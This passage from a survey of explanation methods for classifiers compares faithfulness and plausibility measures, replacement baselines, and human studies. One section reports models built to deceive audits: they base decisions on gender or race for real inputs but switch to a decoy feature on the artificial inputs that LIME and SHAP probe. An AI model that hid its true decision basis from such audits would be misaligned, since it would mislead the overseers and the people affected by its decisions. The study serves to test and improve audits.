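$I$ describes a change to the input, and $\mathbb{E}_I$ is the average over all changes in the test. When the changes delete words, $I$ is 1 for each deleted word and 0 for the rest, so $I^{\top}\phi$ is the sum of the deleted words' scores. Lower infidelity is better.

A's scores for "fit" and "poor" are 0.25 and 0.20, so they predict that deleting both words will lower the probability by 0.45. The observed fall is 0.50, so the squared difference is 0.05² = 0.0025.

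One deletion gives little evidence for comparing two methods, but the runs for the first table provide four. Suppose B's method gave +0.20 to "cheap", +0.20 to "poor" and 0 to everything else.

| Words deleted | Observed fall | Predicted by A's scores | Squared gap | Predicted by B's scores | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "fit", "poor" | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.0025 | 0.20 | 0.0900 |
| "cheap", "poor" | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.0009 | 0.40 | 0.0484 |
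| All except "fit", "poor" | 0.02 | −0.05 | 0.0049 | 0.20 | 0.0324 |
| All except "cheap", "poor" | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.0001 | 0.00 | 0.0576 |
| Average | | | 0.0021 | | 0.0571 |

B's scores are much worse at predicting what the classifier does. They are least accurate for the first deletion, because they assign no importance to "fit".

The tester's choice of deletions can hide this difference. Both sets of scores add up to 0.40, which is exactly how much deleting every word lowers the probability if the base value of 0.50 is the classifier's output for an empty text. A test with only that deletion would therefore give both A and B a perfect infidelity of 0. Yeh and colleagues proved that any scores with the right total are optimal when the only change tested is from the full input to the baseline.

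### Tests with a known answer

Perturbation tests infer which features a classifier used from how its output changes when the input changes, but if the classifier is simple enough, a researcher can read those features directly from the model. Ribeiro and colleagues used such classifiers to test LIME on reviews of books and DVDs, with 1,600 reviews for training and 400 for testing in each dataset. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words for any one review, so they knew every word behind each prediction. LIME and three other methods then picked up to ten words per review as an explanation. The researchers measured recall, the share of the words used by the classifier that appeared in the explanation.

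LIME's average recall was above 90% for both types of classifier on both datasets. A greedy method, which deletes the most influential word, then the next, until the decision changes, did badly on the decision trees because deleting a single word often doesn't change a tree's decision. For example, a tree might call a review negative if it contains "poor" or "broke". When a review contains both, deleting only one of them changes nothing. Comprehensiveness has the same weakness. A rationale consisting only of "poor" would score 0 on that review, even though the word is enough for the decision.

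The result is good evidence that LIME can find the relevant words in simple models, but it is less informative about the rest of the explanation. Recall does not fall when an explanation includes extra words, so a ten-word list that contains all four words used in a prediction would still have perfect recall. Recall also does not measure whether each word's score has the right sign and size.

Success on simple models also doesn't show that an explanation method will be faithful to complex ones. LIME describes a classifier by a weighted sum of features, which suits logistic regression very well. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful explanation of this form. The features in the explanation can also be unsuitable. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", a list of important image patches can't convey that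 the model relied on the colour of the whole picture. Nobody has a complete list of the features a large neural network uses, which is why people want an explanation method.

Researchers can know part of what a complex model relies on by planting a shortcut for it to learn. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends inserting a word pattern into the training texts, confirming that the trained model relies on it, and checking whether an explanation method ranks it near the top. For instance, researchers could add a nonsense word to most of the negative mount reviews. A method that misses the nonsense word has clearly failed, but one that finds it may still miss subtler evidence, such as a phrase whose words mean little separately.

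Another check replaces a network's learned weights with random numbers. The explanations should then change a great deal, because the network's decisions no longer depend on its training. Guided backpropagation, a method for explaining image classifiers, failed this check. Passing it is a minimum requirement, since even a poor explanation may change when the model does.

### Three choices inside every test

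All three measures favour A on the mount review, but they don't always agree. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) rewrites eight faithfulness measures in a common form and finds that each combines three choices: the comparisons, which are the changed inputs given to the model; the assessment rule, which determines which responses count in the explanation's favour; and the aggregation rule, which combines the results into one number.

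| Measure | Comparisons | Assessment rule | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | The input without the rationale | A larger fall is better | None needed for one comparison |
| Sufficiency | The rationale alone | A smaller fall is better | None needed for one comparison |
| Infidelity | Any chosen set of changes | A smaller squared gap is better | Average |

They then proved that any two of these measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Their proof is an example that uses a classifier with four features, each present or absent, and three sets of scores for the same decision. The figures below are theirs, rescaled so that the classifier's output with all four features present is 1. Infidelity is calculated here by removing one feature at a time.

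| Scores for features 1 to 4 | Top two features | Infidelity (low is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 0.10, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 | 2 and 3 | 0.064 | **0.65** | 0.75 |
| 0.10, 0.05, 0.20, 0.15 | 3 and 4 | 0.070 | 0.70 | **0.95** |

Each explanation does better on one measure. The first exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, so its infidelity is 0. But features 1 and 2 alone give an output of only 0.05, so they are a very poor summary of what the classifier needs.

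Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank two rationales differently only if features interact. If a classifier just added up separate contributions, the fall from removing the rationale and the fall from removing everything else would add up to the whole fall to the base value. A rationale that did better on one measure would then always do better on the other. In the mount example, the two falls would add up to 0.40 for either explanation. They actually add up to 0.52 for A and 0.42 for B, so words interact somewhat in the invented classifier, but not enough to reverse the ranking.

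The proof shows that reversals can happen but doesn't show how often they do. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* surveys earlier evaluations and reports that the method ranked highest by one measure is often ranked lowest by another.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that such conflicts mostly don't come from measurement error. A faithful explanation must make an accurate claim about the model, but it isn't clear from a list of words what the claim is. "Fit, poor" could mean that the decision depends on these words, which comprehensiveness tests, or that these words are enough for the decision, which sufficiency tests. Both claims are about the classifier's behaviour, and one can be true while the other is false. Shanklin and colleagues therefore see no point in looking for one correct measure, and think researchers should choose a measure based on what readers are supposed to learn from the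 explanation. This argument is convincing for the difference between comprehensiveness and sufficiency. It is less clear for technical decisions such as what to put in place of a deleted feature, and they don't settle whether those decisions are part of the claim or part of the procedure for measuring it.

### Reasons for refusing credit

In US lending, the difference between a plausible explanation and a faithful one affects people directly. A lender that refuses someone credit must send a notice stating the "principal reasons". The official interpretation of Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, says that these reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", so a plausible reason is not enough. If a model rejected someone because of a protected characteristic such as race, a notice citing the length of their credit history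 would conceal the discrimination that the law is meant to discourage. A rule change in 2026 left the duty to send notices in place.

The regulation doesn't prescribe a method for finding the principal reasons. Shanklin and colleagues examine a method that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed in 2022 and that the bank later applied to patent. It groups related measurements into factors and compares the applicant with an approved reference applicant. It then uses Shapley values, the calculation behind SHAP, to divide the difference between their risk scores among the factors. A factor's share is the average change in the score when that factor is switched from the reference applicant's value to the real applicant's, over every order in which the factors could be switched. The notice names the factors with the largest shares.

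The choice of reference applicant is open. The notice should explain why the refused applicant fell short of approval, and the official interpretation gives the example of comparing them with people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. Shanklin and colleagues therefore favour a reference close to the threshold. The bank's researchers allow this, but their illustration uses a profile at the favourable 75th percentile on every measurement. Comparison with such a strong applicant might make even an adequate credit history look like a reason for refusal.

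The other choice concerns factors that act together. In the paper's example, a short credit history and high utilization (using much of one's available credit) together raise the risk score by 4 points, but neither raises it alone. Late payments independently add 3 points, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley calculation splits the 4 points equally, giving credit history and utilization 2 points each, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting the utilization figure alone would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either of the named factors. If the applicant's credit file had that figure wrong, nothing in the notice would prompt them to check it.

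Applying the earlier measures to these numbers gives the following results for two possible notices, with the reference applicant's values in place of deleted ones:

| Factors named | Total of Shapley shares | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments, inquiries | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4 |
| Late payments, utilization | 5 | 7 | 6.5 |

The Shapley shares and sufficiency favour the first notice, and comprehensiveness favours the second. Someone checking their file for errors would probably find the second more useful. But the effect of correcting a single factor isn't always a reliable guide either. If either of two bad factors were enough to trigger the penalty, correcting only one would not remove it, so neither would count as a reason. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purpose of the notices supports a reference near the threshold but does not settle how to treat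 factors that act together.

### Inputs the classifier has never seen

Deleting "fit" and "poor" leaves "cheap mount and the was", which no customer would write. The classifier learned from ordinary reviews, so its output for this fragment may be a poor guide to how it classifies them. The broken grammar could cause part of the fall in probability from 0.90 to 0.40. Deleting random pairs of words provides a partial check, because it also breaks the sentence. If random deletions barely change the probability, broken grammar can't be the main cause of the fall.

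A more thorough reply is a procedure called ROAR (remove and retrain). Researchers remove the highest-scoring features from all the data, train a new classifier on what is left, and compare its accuracy with that of a classifier trained after random removals. Inputs with gaps are no longer a problem, because the new classifier was trained on them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls this one of the more defensible tests, though it takes a lot of computation. Its weakness is that the retrained classifier may rely on different features from the original. Without "fit", it might learn to use "size" and lose no accuracy, even if the original relied heavily on "fit".

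Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, go further and reject artificial inputs altogether. (A Rashomon set is a group of models that make similar predictions, possibly for different reasons.) They propose three principles for evaluating explanations. The preferred explanation should be able to change from one input to another, should change when a different model reaches the same predictions in a different way, and should not depend on how the model treats unrealistic inputs. Comparison with human marks violates the second principle, because the marks on the mount review are the same for every classifier.

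Their own test, AXE, uses only real cases. It takes the features an explanation names, finds the cases in the dataset most similar on those features, and predicts the model's output from the model's outputs for those neighbours. The more often this prediction is right, the better the explanations.

They compared AXE with two perturbation measures on ten models built to deceive. On realistic data about credit or crime, each model based its decisions on gender or race alone. On artificial inputs like those LIME and SHAP generate, it used a decoy feature instead. A good test should give a higher score to an explanation that names gender or race than to one that names a decoy. The measure that perturbs the named feature got this wrong for three of the ten models, the measure that perturbs the other features got it wrong for seven, and AXE got it right for all ten. For one credit model, perturbing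 the decoy changed the output by 0.148 on average, while perturbing gender changed it by 0.032. AXE gave the explanation that named gender a score of 1.00 and the one that named the decoy 0.68.

This is strong evidence that someone who controls the model can defeat perturbation tests. The setting also favoured AXE, because each model really used just one feature and each explanation named just one. AXE measures whether a feature predicts the model's output, which can differ from whether the model uses it. If unhappy customers who write "returned" nearly always write "poor" as well, "returned" will predict the classifier's verdicts even if the classifier ignores it. Separating the effects of the two words requires reviews that contain only one of them, and if there are hardly any, someone has to make them up, which is a perturbation test. Using both approaches seems sensible for a classifier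 that nobody has tampered with.

### Replacement values that favour a method

A tester who removes part of an image or a column of a table has to put something in its place, called a baseline, and the choice of baseline can determine which explanation method ranks first. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 15 methods on an image classifier with over 2,000 photographs. It used the deletion test, which replaces pixels, starting with those the explanation ranks as most important, and records how quickly the classifier's output falls. The baselines included black, average colours, random noise and shuffled pixels from nearby. The ranking of the methods changed considerably from one baseline to another.

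They proved that the problem exists even for a linear model. Setting a feature to zero changes the model's output by the feature's weight multiplied by its value, while adding random noise changes it by an amount that depends on the weight but not on the value. Neither kind of method is therefore wrong about the model, but those that multiply weight by value, such as integrated gradients, are optimal when the baseline is zero, and those that report only the weight are optimal when the baseline is added noise.

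The insertion test reverses the deletion test by starting with an image made entirely of replacement pixels and restoring the important original pixels first. Its rankings were much more stable, but this was because 80% of the score came from images far from anything in the classifier's training data. Methods scored well mainly by bringing back a natural-looking image quickly. In the deletion test, 80% of the score came from images that were still fairly natural.

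Picard and colleagues want a baseline that removes information without making the image too strange, and none of the usual ones did both. They propose generating, for each classifier, an image that leaves the network's second-to-last layer at zero. This baseline balanced the two aims better than the existing ones.

Measures for other kinds of data have the same bias. Yeh and colleagues showed that if the infidelity test makes tiny changes to one feature at a time, the gradient (the rate at which the output changes with each feature) scores best. If it removes whole features one at a time, the best method is occlusion, which produces its scores the same way. If it removes groups of features chosen at random in a certain way, Shapley values score best.

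*Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) compares explanation methods on 32 datasets. One of the methods, feature ablation, replaces each feature with its average value and uses the change in output as the feature's score. One of the measures, which runs from −1 to 1, perturbs features and checks whether the changes in output match the scores. On this measure, feature ablation averaged between 0.79 and 0.99 for different groups of models and samples, while a version of SHAP averaged between 0.21 and 0.57. The researchers suspect that feature ablation did so well because it works in nearly the same way as the measure. The second measure, selectivity, removes features cumulatively in order of importance and hardly distinguished the methods. For models in the middle of the accuracy range, feature ablation averaged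 0.488, LIME 0.495 and SHAP 0.500, where lower is better.

If "faithful" means predicting what happens when one feature changes, ablation arguably deserved to win, because it measures exactly that. Its win doesn't show that it is the most faithful method in any other sense. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* makes a similar argument about baselines. Researchers use different baselines to answer different questions, so the paper regards dependence on a baseline as a fault only when researchers don't say which one they used, or present the result as the only correct one.

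In some tests, the amount of text that remains depends on how a method distributes its scores, so the test may remove more information for one method than for another, regardless of their accuracy. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) adjusts for the expected loss, which makes comparisons between methods fairer, but the tester still has to decide how to remove the words.

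### What to report

A faithfulness score depends on so many decisions that it means little unless researchers report them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a ten-item checklist for studies that use attribution scores. It covers the model and the exact output to be explained, what counts as a feature, the baseline, the rule for absent features, and the sampling design. It also includes the mathematical conditions the method satisfies, how much the scores vary between runs, the result of a randomization check, and the known weaknesses that apply. The remaining item is at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability, meaning how little the explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Stability can't replace faithfulness because, as Yeh and colleagues note, an explanation that never changes is perfectly stable but useless.

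For the mount review, most of this can be stated in a few lines. The output is the probability of "negative", the features are single words, and the tester makes words absent by deleting them without replacement. The tester uses the four deletions in the infidelity table and weights them equally. Shanklin and colleagues would also have the tester give a reason for these choices. Deletion suits a developer who wants to know what the classifier would have output if the customer had left out a word. To find out whether the classifier would count praise for the fit as negative, the developer should replace "poor" with "perfect".

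When two results conflict, researchers can use the same checklist to confirm that both tests used the same output, features and baseline, and that random sampling didn't cause the difference. If the conflict remains, the measures probably test different claims, and reporting both is more honest than averaging them.

Even a well-documented result is evidence only of how the model behaves under one kind of change. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter and colleagues (2026) treat perturbation measures of tumour classifiers as complementary evidence of what a model relies on, not as a definitive measure of an explanation's quality.

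## Experiments that measure both on the same models

For the mount review, the faithful explanation is less plausible only because the invented classifier relies on "fit" and treats "cheap" as slightly positive. If its developers retrained it to rely on "cheap" and "poor", explanation B would be both more plausible and more faithful. There is no general reason to expect plausibility and faithfulness to agree or to conflict, so researchers have to measure both on the same models. Their results differ, partly because some of the models rely on sensible evidence and others don't.

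### Methods that do well on both

In *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?*, Lu and Ma (2024) tested the common belief that improving either faithfulness or plausibility reduces the other. They trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on three tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews, detecting what a user wants a voice assistant to do (intent detection), and labelling the topic of newsgroup posts. They used six explanation methods to score the words in each text. The faithfulness tests, which included comprehensiveness and sufficiency, replaced words with padding.

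To measure plausibility, Lu and Ma compared the scores with "expert" interpretations from GPT-4. They gave GPT-4 a text and its label and asked it to rank every word, from the one that contributed most to the label to the one that counted most against it. For the positive review "something the true film buff will enjoy", GPT-4 put "enjoy" first, "true" second and "the" last. Newsgroup posts were too long to rank every word, so GPT-4 listed only the most important ones. Lu and Ma checked GPT-4's rankings against those of one language-processing researcher, on 74 to 86 texts for each model in the first two tasks. The rank correlations were between 0.71 and 0.86.

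The table shows the faithfulness results for BERT on the newsgroup posts, including those for GPT-4's own choice of words.

| Source of the scores | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.89 | −0.06 |
| LIME | 0.69 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Raw attention | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Input × gradient | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.22 | 0.61 |
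| Attention rollout | 0.13 | 0.68 |

The words GPT-4 picked without access to BERT beat those picked by four methods that had access. BERT evidently relied largely on words that a knowledgeable reader would pick, and a faithful explanation of such a classifier is bound to be fairly plausible. This seems to be the paper's best evidence that faithfulness and plausibility can increase together.

The direct evidence on plausibility is weaker. In the first two tasks, Shapley values and LIME shared more than 60% of their top four words with GPT-4. But the texts averaged only 7.4 words in one task and 8.9 in the other, so four words picked at random would share about 54% (4/7.4) and 45% with GPT-4's top four. Over the full rankings, all the methods correlated only weakly with GPT-4. The arbitrary order of words like "will" and "the" can't fully explain the weak correlations, because the human researcher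 and GPT-4 ranked whole texts in much the same way.

The samples were also small, with 78 to 194 texts for each model and task, and Lu and Ma excluded texts containing any word that the models' software split into pieces. Shapley values and LIME work by removing words, which gives them an advantage on tests that also remove words. Lu and Ma conclude that developers could optimise explanation methods for both properties at once. Their results suggest that the two properties need not conflict, but they don't resolve Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to optimising for plausibility.

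### Training networks with object masks

Lu and Ma explained ordinary classifiers. In November 2026, Dembinsky and colleagues instead planted shortcuts in images and trained networks to match masks of the objects. They wanted to know whether more sensible-looking explanations come with more sensible decisions.

They pasted an item of clothing onto a small photograph, at a random position and angle, and the network had to sort the clothing into one of ten classes. They then added one of three shortcuts:

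- **Patch:** a coloured square in the upper left corner indicated the class, like the markers and dark borders in some photographs of skin lesions.
- **Background:** the subject of the photograph went with the class, as if most of the shirts appeared in front of ships.
- **Colour:** a tint over the whole image indicated the class, much as one hospital's equipment might colour all of its images.

The shortcut matched the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. Another version of the dataset had no shortcut. Because the researchers had assembled the images themselves, software could produce an exact mask of the clothing without any manual marking.

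Normal training reduces classification errors. The researchers added a second term based on the mask:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}}$$

Here $\lambda$ sets how much the second term matters. They tried four versions of that term:

| Name in the paper | What the training rewards | How it uses the mask |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The right class for an image with only the object on a plain background | To change the images |
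| Uncertainty | Equal probabilities for all ten classes when a disc covers the object | To change the images |
| Invariance | Attribution scores near zero outside the object | To constrain the scores |
| Alignment | A map of attribution scores that matches the mask | To constrain the scores |

The first version is a way of training but shares its name with the faithfulness measure, so "object-only training" would be clearer. All four come from *VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022), a study of models that answer questions about pictures. Dembinsky and colleagues also tried all four together.

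They measured the results in four ways. The first was accuracy on test images where the shortcut was random and therefore useless. The second was reliance, which they calculated by showing the network only the object, then only the shortcut, and subtracting the second accuracy from the first. The third was plausibility, mainly importance mass (the share of the total attribution that falls on the object), for six explanation methods. The fourth was faithfulness, which they measured with the Decaying Degradation Score:

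$$\text{DDS} = \sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k\,(L_k - M_k), \qquad w_k = \left(1 - \frac{k-1}{n}\right)^3$$

The tester replaces pixels in $n$ steps, starting with those that have the highest attribution scores. $M_k$ is 1 if the network still predicts the original class after step $k$, and 0 if it doesn't. $L_k$ is defined the same way for a second run that starts with the lowest scores. With four steps, the weights $w_k$ are 1, 0.42, 0.13 and 0.02, so the early steps matter most. Suppose the prediction changes at the first step when the highest-scoring pixels go first, but not until the third step when the lowest-scoring pixels go first. The score is then 1 + 0.42 = 1.42, and the same explanation with its ranking reversed would score −1.42.

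When trained without the masks, the networks learned the shortcuts. As the link between shortcut and class became stronger, accuracy rose on test images with the same link and fell on those with random shortcuts.

Constraining the attribution scores raised importance mass by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy on the random-shortcut images by at most 1.6. Using the masks to change the training images raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average, with the clearest gains from object-only training. The researchers chose the value of $\lambda$ that gave the highest accuracy on the same random-shortcut images, which probably overstates the accuracy gains, including the 1.6 points.

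The Invariance term used in training is the share of attribution outside the object, which is 1 minus importance mass. The researchers were therefore scoring the networks on almost exactly what they had trained them to do, which makes the gain in importance mass less surprising. The gains were also clearest for explanation methods that use gradients, as the training did. They were weaker and less consistent for LIME, SHAP and occlusion, which hide parts of the image and record the effect. If the networks had switched to relying on the clothing, those methods should have shown it too.

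Object-only training helped most with patches and strongly linked backgrounds, since removing everything except the object also removes those shortcuts. It helped less with the tint, which also covers the object. Several networks that did better with random shortcuts did worse when the shortcut was still valid, as expected if they relied on it less.

Neither use of the masks reliably made the explanations more faithful. With backgrounds that matched the class 95% of the time, object-only training improved accuracy and reliance, but the faithfulness score fell for all six explanation methods. With patches that matched the class 95% of the time, training with all four terms improved accuracy, reliance and plausibility, but faithfulness again fell. Dembinsky and colleagues think the explanations shifted towards the object more than the network did. The original network relied on the patch, so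 an explanation that pointed to the patch was highly faithful.

Part of the fall may also come from the test. Replacing a few pixels can wipe out much of a small square patch but leave a coat recognisable, so the score may naturally be higher for networks that rely on patches. The results above are for ResNet18, a convolutional network. Faithfulness improved more often in a vision transformer, which had lower scores to begin with.

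Ying and colleagues had already found that predictions were more accurate when explanations were both plausible and faithful, but not when they were plausible but unfaithful. When they trained models on random regions instead of the ones people had marked, the gains from their method disappeared. With earlier methods, random regions had also improved accuracy.

### Training text classifiers on marked words

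Training on human marks has also had mixed results for text. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) trained four language models on six datasets, with an extra training term that pulled the models' attention towards the marked words. BERT became better at recognising arguments about unfamiliar topics, but the benefits varied by task and model. The results did not support the researchers' expectation that marks would help most when the marked words alone were enough for the right prediction.

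Such training may not even make explanations more plausible. In *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two sizes of BERT and RoBERTa to detect biased sentences in the news, with and without a loss term for words that experts had marked. They measured plausibility with AUROC, the probability that a marked word gets a higher attribution score than an unmarked one, so guessing would score 0.5. The table shows the best of three explanation methods for each model.

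| Model | Normal training | With experts' marks |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, base | 0.583 | 0.566 |
| BERT, large | 0.621 | 0.535 |
| RoBERTa, base | 0.687 | 0.674 |
| RoBERTa, large | 0.620 | 0.661 |

Agreement with the experts rose for only one of the four models. On average, the experts had marked fewer than two words per biased sentence, which may have been too few to learn from.

Chen and colleagues found no consistent relationship between these figures and their measure of faithfulness. To compute that measure, they masked the experts' words, restored the original activity in up to 30 of the model's attention heads, and checked how well the model could again separate biased from unbiased sentences. This tests whether a few components carry most of the relevant information, but not whether the model used the words with high attribution scores, so the finding is only limited evidence about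 whether plausible explanations are faithful.

### When several clues point the same way

*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, November 2026) gives a clearer case in which the two properties diverge. It audits language models that return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. The name "System 1" comes from the psychologists' term for fast, intuitive thinking.

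The comparison of attributions used 100 texts. Sixty were pairs of sentences from e-SNLI, a dataset in which people had highlighted the words that show whether one sentence follows from another. The other 40 were invented notes about emergency patients, in which Delaunay had planted clinical signs, such as very low blood pressure, and sometimes an alarming detail of no diagnostic value. For correct predictions by one small model, Tev1-0.8B, the table gives the percentage of the highest-scoring words that people had highlighted or that fell in the sentences with clinical signs.

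| Method | In sentences with clinical signs | Highlighted by people |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 55.1 | 59.1 |
| LIME | 50.0 | 57.5 |
| SHAP | 48.3 | 56.5 |
| Random | 32.5 | 21.6 |

Leave-one-out scores each word by removing it alone and recording the fall in probability. It agreed best with both references but was less faithful than LIME and SHAP when Delaunay removed words cumulatively. But the differences in agreement are small given so few texts. The agreement measure is also lenient, because it counts any word in the right sentence, even one with no clinical meaning.

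One note describes a man with "sudden facial droop and slurred speech", and a larger model gave a 98.7% probability that he needed immediate care. Because several words pointed to a stroke, removing any one of them changed the probability by less than one percentage point. Leave-one-out ranked "minutes", "droop", "glasses", "arrived" and "insistence" highest. SHAP, which removes words in many combinations, ranked "slurred", "ambulance", "sudden", "emergency" and "droop" highest. In this case, contrary to the averages, the more faithful method also gave the more plausible explanation.

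The pattern is different again when we compare models instead of methods. Across the six decision models that Delaunay explained, comprehensiveness for SHAP ranged from 0.48 to 0.60, and the share of top words that fell in the sentences with clinical signs ranged from 40% to 58%. The two models with the highest comprehensiveness also had the highest shares. The rank correlation between the two measures is 0.71, but six models are too few to rule out chance. The link, if real, is probably because more capable models rely more on real clinical signs. The model with the highest share classified 99.7% of the full set of emergency notes correctly, compared with only 49% for the model with the lowest share.

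Delaunay also gave the models artificial rules, for example that any note containing the code word "saffron" is an emergency. Most of the larger models followed these rules, even when the patient had only a minor sunburn. Because the researcher had written the rules, the correct explanation was known. When either of two code words was enough to trigger the rule, 64% of the top words that leave-one-out picked were code words, compared with at least 97% for SHAP. A doctor who hadn't seen the rule would find a faithful explanation implausible, because the model relied on "saffron", which is not a medical reason for urgent treatment.

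### Matching the classifier or matching people

*CAuSE* (December 2025) reports a trade-off between the two properties for written explanations. The method trains a small language model to explain the decisions of classifiers that process pictures and text together. A simpler version learns only from reference explanations, while the full version also learns to behave like the classifier. People wrote the reference explanations for two of the three datasets. GPT-4o generated those for the third, a set of memes, and the researchers checked and revised them by hand.

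The researchers compared the two versions on four classifiers and all three datasets. To measure faithfulness, they altered a classifier's internal representation of an input until the decision changed, then checked whether the explainer's answer changed in the same way. The full version scored higher in all 12 comparisons. They measured plausibility with standard scores for similarity to the reference explanations. On BLEU-1, which is based on shared words, the full version scored lower in 11 comparisons and tied in the other. The gap was at most 0.04 for memes and for pairs of pictures and sentences, and between 0.08 and 0.42 for questions about pictures.

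In one example, a classifier answered "yes" when asked whether a picture showed a storm. The full version's explanation was "yes because it is black and white". It got a low similarity score because the human explanation mentioned dark clouds. The researchers think the classifier's explanation reveals a shortcut, which would make it useful. Running the classifier on a colour version of the picture would be a simple way to check.

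The researchers' own ratings show that similarity to a reference text is a poor substitute for a person's judgement. Two annotators rated 150 explanations from 1 to 5 for how coherently they justified the prediction, and were told to disregard how a person would have reasoned. For questions about pictures, the full version averaged 2.53 and the simpler one 1.90, although the full version shared fewer words with the human explanations. These ratings don't quite measure plausibility either, but they suggest that the trade-off is mainly between matching the classifier and matching a particular reference text. They also suggest that readers may find an explanation reasonable without having thought of it themselves.

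### Why the findings differ

The references and tests vary so much that the studies are hardly measuring the same relationship:

| Study | Reference for plausibility | Test of faithfulness | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and Ma | GPT-4's choice of words | Replacing words with padding | Two methods do fairly well on both |
| Dembinsky and colleagues | Object masks | Replacing pixels in order | No reliable link |
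| Delaunay | People's highlights and planted signs | Deleting words | The method with the most overlap is less faithful |
| *CAuSE* | Explanations written by people or GPT-4o | Comparing answers after internal changes | Trade-off |

The most important difference is probably the models. BERT seems to have relied mostly on sensible words in Lu and Ma's tasks, so more faithful methods could also be more plausible. The networks with planted shortcuts relied on squares and tints, so a faithful explanation had to look wrong. In the experiments by Kamp and colleagues, which used the same human marks for each model, BERT generally became less confident when given only the marked words, while ModernBERT, a newer model, generally became more confident.

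The choice of faithfulness test can also reverse a result. In *ICE*, the words that attention picked out for Llama-3.2 on e-SNLI beat random words 86% of the time when the researchers deleted the rest of the text. When they replaced the rest with words from other texts, the figure fell to 43%, which is worse than chance. A study of plausibility and faithfulness could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same explanations. Shanklin and colleagues proved that this kind of disagreement is possible, though here it comes from how the tester removes words rather than from the formula.

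Averages can also hide what happens for individual decisions. Lu and Ma compared methods by their average scores, while the near-zero correlation in *ICE* came from comparing individual texts, with samples large enough to detect a correlation of 0.14 in most cases. Both results can be true, because a method can do better than its rivals on both measures while its most plausible explanations are no more faithful than its others. For someone looking at a single decision, the comparison of individual texts is more relevant, and it gives no reason to treat plausibility as a sign of faithfulness.

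Almost all of these studies used masks, highlights or texts that existed before the explanations. None asked people whether each feature in an explanation should count, so we don't know how direct answers would compare with the faithfulness scores. In the stroke note, "ambulance" was part of the sentence Delaunay planted as a distraction, which says that the man came by ambulance "at a relative's insistence". SHAP ranked the word second, but this doesn't count towards its plausibility because the word was in a planted sentence. A triage nurse might accept arrival by ambulance as a modest reason for urgency, or might dismiss it because a relative had insisted on it. Asking a few nurses about the words that SHAP and leave-one-out rank differently would show whether leave-one-out is more plausible or just closer to the planted sentences.

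## Do plausibility judgements lead to better decisions?

A nurse who thinks "ambulance" is a poor reason for calling a patient urgent still has to decide what to do with the patient. Plausibility judgements only help if they improve such decisions, or the decision whether to use a classifier at all. The experiments are fairly encouraging about people's ability to find out that a classifier is flawed, but much less so about their ability to tell which of its outputs are wrong.

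### Finding out that a classifier is flawed

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They picked 20 training photos so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photos, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photos with the classifier's answers. Eight answers were right, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same photos with LIME explanations and answered the questions again. Three evaluators read the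 answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is a large change for such a small study, and it's the change one would hope for. But no group looked at the photos a second time without explanations, and a second look at two such telling mistakes might have been enough to change some students' minds. Noticing the shortcut also didn't always lead students to distrust the classifier. Only two students failed to mention the background at the end, so at least one of the three who still trusted the classifier had mentioned it.

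In two other experiments, online workers with no expertise in machine learning used explanations of the newsgroup classifiers. In the first, they chose between the classifier that relied on words like "Posting" and a cleaned version, trained after the researchers had removed many such words. The original was more accurate on the newsgroup test posts (94.0% against 88.6%), but the cleaned version was more accurate on a new collection of websites about atheism and Christianity (69.0% against 57.3%). Each worker saw explanations of up to six posts, with up to six words each. Most picked the cleaned version, whichever of two explanation methods they saw, although going by test accuracy alone would have led them to pick the worse classifier.

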